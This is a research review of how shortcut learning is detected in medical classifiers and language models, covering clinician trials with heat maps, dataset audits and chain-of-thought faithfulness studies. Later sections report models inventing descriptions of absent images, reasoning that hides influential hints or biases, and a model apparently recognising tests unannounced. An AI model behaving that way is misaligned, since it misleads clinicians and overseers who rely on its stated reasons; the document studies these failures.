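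The sound pipeline of Bolaños and colleagues exposed three of four learned shortcuts without being given the cues in advance. There is less evidence about how often it raises false alarms. It produced no descriptions of the extra sounds for classifiers trained without them, but the recordings used to explain those classifiers apparently did not contain the sounds either. The clearest control is the dog classifier, which was trained on recordings with a clock but did not learn to rely on it.

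For an applause classifier trained without laughter, the pipeline also reported cues that nobody had planted, "crowd noise" and "beep". Crowd noise could be a real shortcut, since people had labelled 21 of the 30 recordings as containing crowd sounds, but only an intervention test could confirm it. The beep probably came from the pipeline itself, which cuts recordings into short pieces. Half of the recordings contained music, and a fragment of music can sound like a beep.

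Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use a network's mistakes to search for spurious cues in images. They break down its internal descriptions of image patches into about ten recurring concepts. For each misclassified image, they calculate a small change to the description that would make the correct answer more likely. Suppose a network uses water to recognise waterbirds. If it misclassifies a waterbird on land, the correction tends to add the water concept, and if it misclassifies a landbird on water, the correction tends to remove it. Concepts for the birds change less consistently, so a concept that often changes in this way is probably a spurious cue.

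On a standard set of such bird photographs, the concepts with high scores consistently showed mostly background. Suppressing the top-ranked concepts raised accuracy for the worst-affected group by up to 17.9 percentage points, without retraining. The results were less clear for photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was the person's sex. No concept had a correlation with sex above 0.4, but suppressing the top-ranked ones still raised accuracy for the worst-affected group by up to 10.4 points.

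To use this method, the engineer would need correctly labelled X-rays that the network gets wrong because of the tag, but would not have to suspect the tag beforehand. These could be X-rays from other classes that have the tag, or X-rays from the tag's own class that lack it. If every X-ray from that class has the tag and no others do, relying on the tag causes no mistakes, so the method can't be used.

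## Clinicians shown a biased model with heat maps

The engineer in that experiment inspects a network before a hospital uses it. If the engineer misses a shortcut, the clinicians who use the network may still notice a problem. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes US guidance that relies partly on clinicians noticing, and that asks developers to make a model's logic clear enough for them to review. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians do notice in a randomised trial with 457 of them. These participants diagnosed patients, whereas the 200 users in the earlier study rated a dog classifier.

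### Age as a shortcut to heart failure

The trial grew out of experiments that Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) described in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*. They studied 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous lack of oxygen. Its usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and doctors often struggle to tell which a patient has.

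The researchers first trained networks to predict patients' traits from their chest X-rays. The AUC was 0.96 for sex, 0.91 for a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more, and 0.72 for an age of 63 or more. In two much larger public collections, the AUC for age was 0.90 and 0.95. Heat maps for age highlighted joints and bones, so the researchers suspect that the networks used bone density.

They then selected training data in which one trait matched the diagnosis of heart failure perfectly. In the age version, every patient with heart failure was 63 or older and every other patient was younger. In the test set of 111 patients, the traits were unrelated to heart failure. A network trained on the age-skewed data had an AUC of only 0.66 on this test. To check whether such a network had learned age instead, the researchers measured how well its heart-failure score predicted the patient's age group.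 A network that relies on the shortcut predicts age group well and heart failure poorly.

Another training method raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.84. The researchers first trained the whole network to detect pneumonia on data without the skew, and then adjusted only its last layer on the skewed heart-failure data.

### Three biased models

The trial ran from April 2022 to January 2023 and recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant saw up to nine vignettes, which gave a patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD had caused each patient's respiratory failure. Accuracy was the share of these judgments that agreed with the reference diagnosis.

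The first two vignettes had no model output and provided a baseline. In the next six, a model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. Three of these used a standard model and three used a biased one. The last vignette instead included advice from a hypothetical colleague.

A copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah describes three biased models, and each participant saw only one of them.

| Biased diagnosis | When the model always gave a high score |
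|---|---|
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | The patient's BMI was 30 or more |
| COPD | The X-ray had gone through a certain image filter |

The scores for the other two diagnoses were the standard ones. Participants did not know which kind of model they were seeing.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone. They made the maps with Grad-CAM, a version of the class activation map that gets its weights from gradients. The maps appeared only for scores above 50. The researchers expected the biased models to reduce clinicians' accuracy and the maps to offset part of the loss.

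According to the University of Michigan, the researchers trained the network behind the biased pneumonia scores to predict age. Its maps highlighted bones outside the lungs, while the standard model's map for a patient with pneumonia highlighted a relevant area of lung. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered the biased models' maps obviously wrong because they focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease.

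### What happened to accuracy

| Model | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

Clinicians shown a biased model were 2.3 points more accurate with heat maps than without them (the table's figures differ by 2.2 because of rounding). The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference was not statistically significant. The trial does not rule out a useful effect, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without a model.

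The loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. One would expect this if they followed models that gave too many high scores.

In the watermark and hospital-tag experiments, heat maps often highlighted a cue whether or not the network used it. In this study, the maps correctly showed that the model was using irrelevant parts of the image, and the problem was how clinicians read them. The University of Michigan describes a patient without pneumonia whom some clinicians diagnosed with it even though the heat map highlighted bones.

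To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to know that evidence of pneumonia should be in the lungs, notice that the highlighted area is elsewhere, and then discount the score. The accuracy figures can't show which of these steps failed. Some clinicians may have noticed the odd map and followed the score anyway. Clinicians who see highlighted collarbones would also have to infer that the model is using age. The image filter is even harder to identify from a map, because its effect is spread across the image.

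AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Training might therefore help, although the trial did not test this. Radiologists might also read the maps better than these participants, who were relatively young (median age 34) and worked in general hospital care. But the participants were answering an online survey, and an editorial published with the trial warns that time pressure in real hospitals would probably make such errors worse.

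### Unsafe advice in intensive care

A smaller experiment recorded where doctors look when a model gives bad advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse and a monitor. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation and could change their doses. The researchers had invented the recommendations, some safe and some unsafe, and displayed four kinds of explanation beside each one, including similar training examples and the importance of each input.

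Eye-tracking glasses recorded how often a physician's gaze rested on each object. The screen with the recommendation drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real increase. The physicians' ratings of how useful each explanation was did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

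The physicians' final vasopressor doses differed from the recommendation by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute when the advice was unsafe and 0.04 when it was safe. This suggests that they often rejected the unsafe doses, perhaps because an experienced physician can recognise a dangerous dose without an explanation. A high pneumonia score for an 82-year-old with breathing problems is harder to recognise as wrong, so clinicians would need the explanation more.

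### What the stronger studies found

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The median study had ten clinicians, and 37 of the studies used feature attributions such as heat maps. The table counts only studies that measured an outcome directly.

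| Outcome | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 |

The figure for diagnostic decisions overstates how much explanations helped. One of the positive results is from a study of 35 neurosurgeons, whose accuracy was 82.5 percent without a model, 87.7 percent with its predictions and 88.5 percent with predictions and heat maps. The model helped, but adding heat maps did not significantly improve accuracy. When the explanations led surgeons to change a decision, 31 percent of the changes were wrong.

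That study is one of only eight that the reviewers rated as having a low risk of bias. In another, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations, and the extra detail lowered their accuracy. In a third, 45 physicians in an emergency department used a model with Grad-CAM maps on real patients with possible COVID-19. They did not change their diagnoses, so the maps gave no benefit, but a bad model might not have misled them either.

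Other kinds of explanation did better in some of the eight studies. In the largest, 118 people saw either heat maps or counterfactual images (X-rays altered to change the model's answer). The counterfactual images led to better understanding and more trust than the heat maps did. However, the participants were not experts, and greater trust is not an advantage if the model is biased. In a study at six hospitals, 46 clinicians generally found explanations based on anatomical landmarks useful for ultrasound in pregnancy.

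The two positive safety results came from studies of 10 and 16 clinicians. One study presented arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases, so both encouraged clinicians to compare alternatives. The reviewers also mention an experiment with 92 radiologists in which heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. They left it out of their main analysis because it used hand-designed explanations.

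The review says the field has no randomised controlled trials, but it does not include the Michigan trial, which had almost four times as many participants as the largest study it covers. The trial's result agrees with the review's conclusion that heat maps often improve clinicians' opinion of a model without protecting them from its mistakes.

### One patient or many cases

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods give false reassurance about individual decisions. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument that explanations can help people understand a model in general, but that a user often can't tell whether the explanation of one decision makes sense. The user then falls back on intuition, for example by assuming that a model recognised a kidney because its heat map highlights one.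 HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes a similar argument by Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding".

The Michigan trial supports part of this argument. Heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model, even when the maps were clearly wrong. But clinicians shown biased models were slightly more accurate with the maps than without them, which suggests that the maps did not give false reassurance. Other work, such as the breast-cancer study, provides evidence that explanations can make matters worse.

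Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem with explaining individual decisions mainly affects images, where a single pixel has no meaning of its own. When a model uses patient records, an explanation can identify a feature such as BMI or blood glucose, and a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason for the prediction. Such an explanation would have made the shortcut in the biased heart-failure model explicit. A doctor might still have accepted it, since obesity does raise the risk of heart failure. Cinà and colleagues also recommend training users, and compare explanations to significance testing, which researchers still use even though they often misuse p-values.

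They also reply that explanations are for developers too, who can use them to discard an implausible model before testing it on patients. *Clinical deployment environments* (2022) likewise recommends explanations for developers who troubleshoot models and auditors who check them. The *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests looking for systematic bias across many cases and comparing the most important features in correct and incorrect predictions.

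The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports a 2020 talk in which Ghassemi recommended explanations for audits, but said that doctors mainly need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from a different population. The remaining disagreement is therefore largely about whether to show explanations to treating clinicians.

The evidence on developers and auditors comes mostly from case studies rather than trials. Sorting many heat maps revealed the horse tag and the padded borders of the aeroplane photographs, but the same method often failed when nearly all the images contained the cue.

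Averaging heat maps over many images can also be misleading. In *DEPICT*, Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024) built 100 classifiers for pictures of coloured shapes and gave each shape a known weight in the classifier's decision. They then measured how much the heat maps overlapped with each shape, averaged over the test set. This overlap had a correlation with the true weights of only 0.08 for Grad-CAM and 0.73 for LIME, which alters parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output.

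The team's own method, DEPICT, reached 0.92 without using heat maps. It starts with captions that list the shapes in each picture, shuffles one shape among the captions, and uses an image generator to make new pictures from them. The importance of a shape is

AUC on pictures from the original captions − AUC on pictures from the shuffled captions.

This is an intervention test for a whole set of images. An auditor could use it to measure a model's reliance on a cue they already suspect, if the generator can change only that cue.

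## Language and vision-language models that explain themselves in words

Clinicians in the Michigan trial had to work out from heat maps why a model had used a patient's bones. A language model can write out reasons for its answer, and a vision-language model can do the same for questions about images, so in principle the explanation could identify a shortcut. People also use these general-purpose models in far more settings than they use X-ray classifiers, including medicine, lending and hiring.

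### Medical questions with the image removed

Developers often test vision-language models on exam questions that combine a short description of a patient, one or more medical images and a list of possible answers. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft checked how much the images contributed. They gave six models questions from two collections, named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA, with and without the images. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians said require the image. Random guessing would get 20 percent of these right. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of the models.

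| Model | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | 175 questions, with image | 175 questions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 37.3 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

A correct answer without the image is not always a shortcut. Clinicians who rated the collections found that the text alone was enough to answer most JAMA questions, and a good doctor would use that text too. The 175 questions are better evidence of shortcuts, because their text often asks only for the diagnosis. GPT-4o scored 3.4 percent on them because it usually refused to answer, which is the right response when the image is missing.

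To find out what the other models were using, the researchers changed the answer options. Shuffling them lowered GPT-5's accuracy without images from 37.7 to 32.0 percent. This is a difference of only ten questions, so chance may explain much of the drop. Replacing the wrong answers with options from unrelated questions had a clearer effect.

| Wrong answers replaced | GPT-5 without image | GPT-5 with image |
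|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Unrelated options made the question easier when the image was included. They also eliminated GPT-5's advantage over guessing without the image, so the original options must have helped. Examiners tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, which may reveal the answer. Many of the questions are also online, so the models may have memorised some of them in training. Neither clue would be available in a clinic, where no one supplies a list of five diagnoses.

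In another test, the researchers replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 apparently followed the new image about half the time. The researchers also acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret.

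### Results from 2026

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six collections of questions about images and videos. On average, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy when the researchers left out the images. Results for individual models vary more. The accuracies without images below are calculated from the numbers of correct answers that the team published for two collections with five options per question.

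| Model | Microscopy, with images | Microscopy, without | General medicine, with images | General medicine, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 77.8% | 37.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor with images and lower without them, so more of its score depended on the images. Even without images, it still scored much higher than it would have by guessing.

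Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same collection, it beat every leading model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The held-out questions had the same patterns as the training questions, much as the test images from the hypothetical clinics had the same letter as the training images.

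The team suggests removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without its image. This left about a quarter of the questions in three collections, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on microscopy fell to 15.4 percent. That is below the 20 percent expected from guessing, probably because the procedure also removes easy questions and those a model happened to guess correctly. The resulting scores are useful for comparing models but underestimate how well they read images.

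Later tests found the same problem in other specialties. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) reports that, without images, GPT-5.4 averaged 46.9 percent accuracy and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 53.5 percent, far above chance. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and Lasik, 2026) tested models on questions from Polish specialist exams. GPT-5.6 was the only model to beat the approximate human score on the questions that allowed a comparison. Yet the models did better than chance even when given only the answer options, without the question or image.

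### Swapping the X-ray

Removing an image shows what a model does without one, which may differ from what it does when an image is present. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, therefore kept the question and swapped the X-ray for another patient's. If the question was whether the X-ray showed fluid around the lungs, the new patient either had the same answer as the first or the opposite one. A model that reads the image should change its answer more often in the second case. The researchers took the questions that a model had first answered correctly and calculated

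effect of the image's label = share of answers changed by an opposite-label swap − share changed by a same-label swap.

For MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical model, this difference was 53.5 − 23.9 = 29.6 percentage points. For Mistral-Small-4 it was 15.0 − 13.6 = 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything, so its difference was 0. The other two vision-language models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B, clearly used the image.

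Accuracy was a poor measure of whether a model relied on the image. In one group of 452 questions, the correct answer was always "yes", and a language model that received no images scored 91.8 percent, higher than any model that was given the images.

The three vision-language models that used the image kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label. A simple classifier that saw only the X-ray kept 40.5 percent of its correct answers, so much of the problem may come from misreading the new image rather than from the wording of the questions. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 percent, while the systems scored 50 to 73 percent.

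### Descriptions of images that were never there

Leading models' written explanations did not reliably reveal that the models had answered without an image. Asadi and colleagues asked the models 200 questions about images without attaching any image. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time. Adding instructions common in such tests raised the rate to between 90 and 100 percent for most models.

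When a model answered exam questions in this way, its reasoning often described an image that would have justified the answer, without mentioning any clue in the text. The researchers found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and ones based on real images. When Gu and colleagues inspected models' explanations by hand, they also found correct answers accompanied by invented findings.

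Such an explanation is more misleading than a heat map over the wrong part of an X-ray. A clinician can see that a heat map highlights the collarbone instead of the lung, but a sentence about a shadow in the lower right lung looks like a proper reason, and the clinician would have to check it against the image. The answer also might not reveal that the image had failed to upload.

When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. They suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it answers as if it had an image. They based this hypothesis on the model's answers and did not examine its internal activity. Whether or not the hypothesis is correct, asking a model to guess may understate how many questions it can answer without the image.

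### Hints in the question

Researchers have studied written explanations more directly by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the hint appears in the model's reasoning. This reasoning is usually a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text written before the answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that these features changed the models' answers without appearing in the reasoning.

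Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, they put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

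Young repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using the same six categories of hint and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer, and Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. Young then used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning presented the hint as something the answer depended on.

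| Hint | What the model was told | Influenced answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags in the question contain this answer as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
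| Unethical information | Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth kind moved the target answer to the first position, and Young left it out of these rates because it influenced only 186 answers. Some of those 186 switches may have been ordinary variation between runs. If 186 of the 650 consistency cases were too, more than a quarter of those cases involved no influence to acknowledge.

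Across the five hints in the table, the acknowledgement rate was 69.7 percent, ranging from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 percent, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the increase is not evidence that models have become more open about using hints.

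The measured rate depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the sycophancy hint, the judge gave a rate of 53.9 percent, while a second method, which first searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor said", gave 97.3 percent. The reasoning apparently mentioned the professor almost every time, but often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

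In a rough keyword search, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers, so people who read only the final answer would learn much less. Young suggests that models suppress the information. But part of the gap may simply be because the prompt asked the model to select one answer, and a short reply has little room for reasons.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model's stated reasoning must mention a hint to be faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it need not. But reasoning that omits the cue is of little use to someone looking for a shortcut, even if it is otherwise accurate.

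### Cues learned in training

A hint in a prompt differs from a spurious cue that a model learned to use because it was reliable in training. The few results on learned cues are less encouraging. Young reports that Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, in a setting that increased the model's use of hints, and that its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

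*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which a model trained on arithmetic problems that came with a usually reliable hint. As training went on, the model followed wrong hints much more often, but its reasoning still rarely mentioned them. Four changes to the training method made the model mention the hint considerably more often, by making its answer depend more on the written reasoning and less directly on the prompt.

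Models may also be less likely to acknowledge a cue that helps them. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Spurious cues usually help in training, so acknowledgment rates for hints that point to wrong answers may overstate how often models acknowledge ordinary shortcuts.

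### Looking for influences that nobody planted

An inserted hint is a known cue, like the tags that researchers planted in image classifiers, so the experimenter knows what to look for in the reasoning and can ask the same question without the hint. A developer who suspects nothing has only the reasoning to go on. If it mentions no strange influence, there may have been none, or the model may have left it out. The developer can't work out which is more likely from a 70 percent acknowledgement rate for planted hints, because nobody knows how common other influences are or whether models report them as often.

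Hints are also unusually easy to put into words, since most of them are sentences that state an answer. A model that favours the option most like the others has no such sentence to repeat. Young's method also examined the reasoning only when a hint had changed the answer, so it can't measure how often reasoning mentions a hint that had no effect. The main weakness of the heat maps was a similar error, highlighting tags that the model hadn't used.

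Researchers can test explanations without planting hints by looking for contradictions. A model might say that river A is longer than river B and then, when asked the reverse question, that B is longer than A. If it gives plausible reasons both times, at least one set of reasons must be unsound. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studied inconsistencies of this general kind on standard questions and found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful. A contradiction is evidence of a flaw in the reasoning, but it doesn't identify what influenced the answer.

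*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for factors that affect a model's decisions but that its reasoning rarely mentions. A language model reads 30 sample cases, such as loan applications, and suggests factors that might matter. For each factor, the software writes two versions of many applications, meant to differ only in that factor, and compares the tested model's decisions. It reports the factor if the effect is statistically significant and the model's reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

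In one test, the versions of each loan application differed by a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair, it described the same debts as a decisive problem in the application it rejected and as acceptable in the one it approved. A loan officer who read either explanation alone would have had no reason to suspect that religion affected the decision.

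The search covered seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. It found effects of gender and ethnicity that people had already identified by hand. It also found effects they had not identified, including those of Spanish fluency in hiring and a formal tone in loan applications. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain factors, the search found 34 of the 40 biases.

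This intervention test can find factors that no person has specified, but only those that the language model suggests. The edited applications may also differ in unintended ways. An automatic check removed 42 percent of the candidate factors for this reason, but some flawed ones may have remained. A person must still decide whether a factor is legitimate, as English proficiency might be for some jobs.

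### Translating internal activity into text

Some newer methods examine a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn a vector of its activity into a description, and another copy to rebuild the vector from that description. The better the rebuilt vector matches the original, the more of its information the description must contain. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had apparently recognised a test without saying so. The method comes closer to finding an unknown cue, because nobody has to specify in advance what the description should mention. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding, not true descriptions, so the researchers checked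 their findings with other methods.

The need for such tools may be growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey writes that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already relies on it for some of its monitoring, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

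## Dataset audits, local testing and the documents that travel with a model

Developers can also look for a context dependence without explaining the model. They can examine the training data before building it, or test the finished model at the hospitals that will use it. A hospital that adopts the model later can use these findings only if the developers write them down.

### Two conditions for a shortcut

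A cue can become a shortcut only if it helps predict the label and a model can find it in the input. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) based an audit called G-AUDIT on these two conditions. The team works at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. For each attribute recorded with the data, such as a patient's age or the year of a scan, the audit calculates two numbers, one for each condition.

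The first is utility, which measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = *H*(label) − *H*(label, once the attribute is known).

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A diagnosis that is equally likely to be present or absent has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain one has an entropy of 0. The second number, detectability, measures how much of the attribute a network can recover from the input. The researchers train a network on part of the data to predict the attribute, apply it to the rest, and use the same kind of formula to compare its predictions with the true values.

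In the example of the two clinics, half of all the patients are sick, so the diagnosis starts with an entropy of 1 bit. Anyone who knows the clinic can guess the diagnosis correctly 80 percent of the time, which lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits. The clinic's utility is therefore 0.28. Because of the letter in the corner, a network can always identify the clinic, so detectability is 1 bit, the highest possible value here. Without the letter or any other trace of the clinic, utility would still be 0.28 but detectability would be about 0, and a network could not use the clinic as a shortcut. (The published scores also include a correction for chance and for the number of categories.)

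A network might also guess the clinic by recognising the disease, since most sick patients come from clinic A. The researchers therefore train one network on sick patients and another on healthy ones, so that signs of the disease don't help either network tell the clinics apart.

They skip this step when the input determines the label, because separating the groups could then create a false link. Suppose injuries and infections both cause deaths in intensive care but are otherwise unrelated. Among patients who died, those without an injury are more likely to have had an infection, so a network could partly predict injuries from signs of infection.

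### What the audit found

Drenkow and colleagues first audited ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, for the task of telling malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
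| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes are unrelated to the patient. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the network's input did not directly include the original height and width. They suggest that these attributes are proxies for the camera or the clinic, which leaves other traces in the picture. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but had no utility.

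If half of the lesions were malignant, a mark with a utility of only 0.05 would still match the diagnosis in about 63 percent of images, compared with 50 percent by chance. The photoacoustic networks were already biased at almost exactly this imbalance.

To estimate the possible damage, the team added an easily visible mark to images and varied its utility. They trained networks on the marked images, then tested them on images where the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark had the same utility as the year or the image size, the AUC was about 0.2 lower than on images with the original pattern. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since a pattern would rarely reverse completely at a new clinic.

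The second audit covered 5,201 passages from medical records. Its three tasks were to judge whether a doctor's wording stigmatised the patient, for example whether "claims" expressed doubt about what the patient said or referred to insurance. In two of them, the medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that used the specialty could still treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95 percent of the paediatric patients were Black.

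The third audit used the records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, and the task was to predict who would die. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements. A missing temperature, for instance, was recorded as a negative number, much as the old pneumonia records used 0 for a normal or unmeasured heart rate.

A high score on both measures shows that a shortcut is available, but a model may not use it. The best evidence that the scores predict real bias comes from an earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT*. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) planted artefacts in medical images and trained hundreds of models, and the audit reliably identified even nearly invisible artefacts that caused bias. For the natural attributes of the skin images, the later study shows only that a network trained to recognise malignant lesions also encoded the year and image height.

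### Attributes that nobody recorded

The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives an example from Mathias Unberath, a senior member of the Johns Hopkins team. One clinic specialises in cancer and often photographs lesions beside a ruler, while a general clinic uses a different camera and seldom includes a ruler. A model trained on photographs from both may associate the ruler and the camera with cancer. The audit would flag the clinic if the dataset recorded it, but would flag the ruler only if someone had noted which photographs contained one.

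Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan report that most public chest X-ray collections do not document the scanner's settings, the exposure or how the images were processed before release. An audit can sometimes detect these indirectly, as one did when image size was a proxy for the camera. An audit of the aeroplane photographs would probably have missed their padded borders, because the researchers added those after the collection was complete.

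Someone also has to judge whether each attribute the audit flags is a legitimate clue or a shortcut, because either can score high. A patient's age, for example, may be a legitimate clue to cancer.

Testing a model on partly covered images requires an outline of the relevant organ but no record of the cue. *Mask of Truth* applied this test to chest X-rays from PadChest. A network trained on whole images detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of 0.86 when the lungs were hidden, but only 0.47 when only the lungs were visible. Showing a looser rectangle around the lungs raised the AUC from 0.47 to 0.91, so the network may have needed tissue just outside the outline. The test shows that there is useful information outside the lungs, but not what it is, and it can't detect a scanner's signature inside them.

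### Corrections that did not travel

Developers who know about a shortcut can try to train a model to avoid it and then test the result. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether such a correction still works at other hospitals. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, combining four tasks, four patient attributes (age, race, sex, and race and sex together), six training methods, 12 settings and three runs of each.

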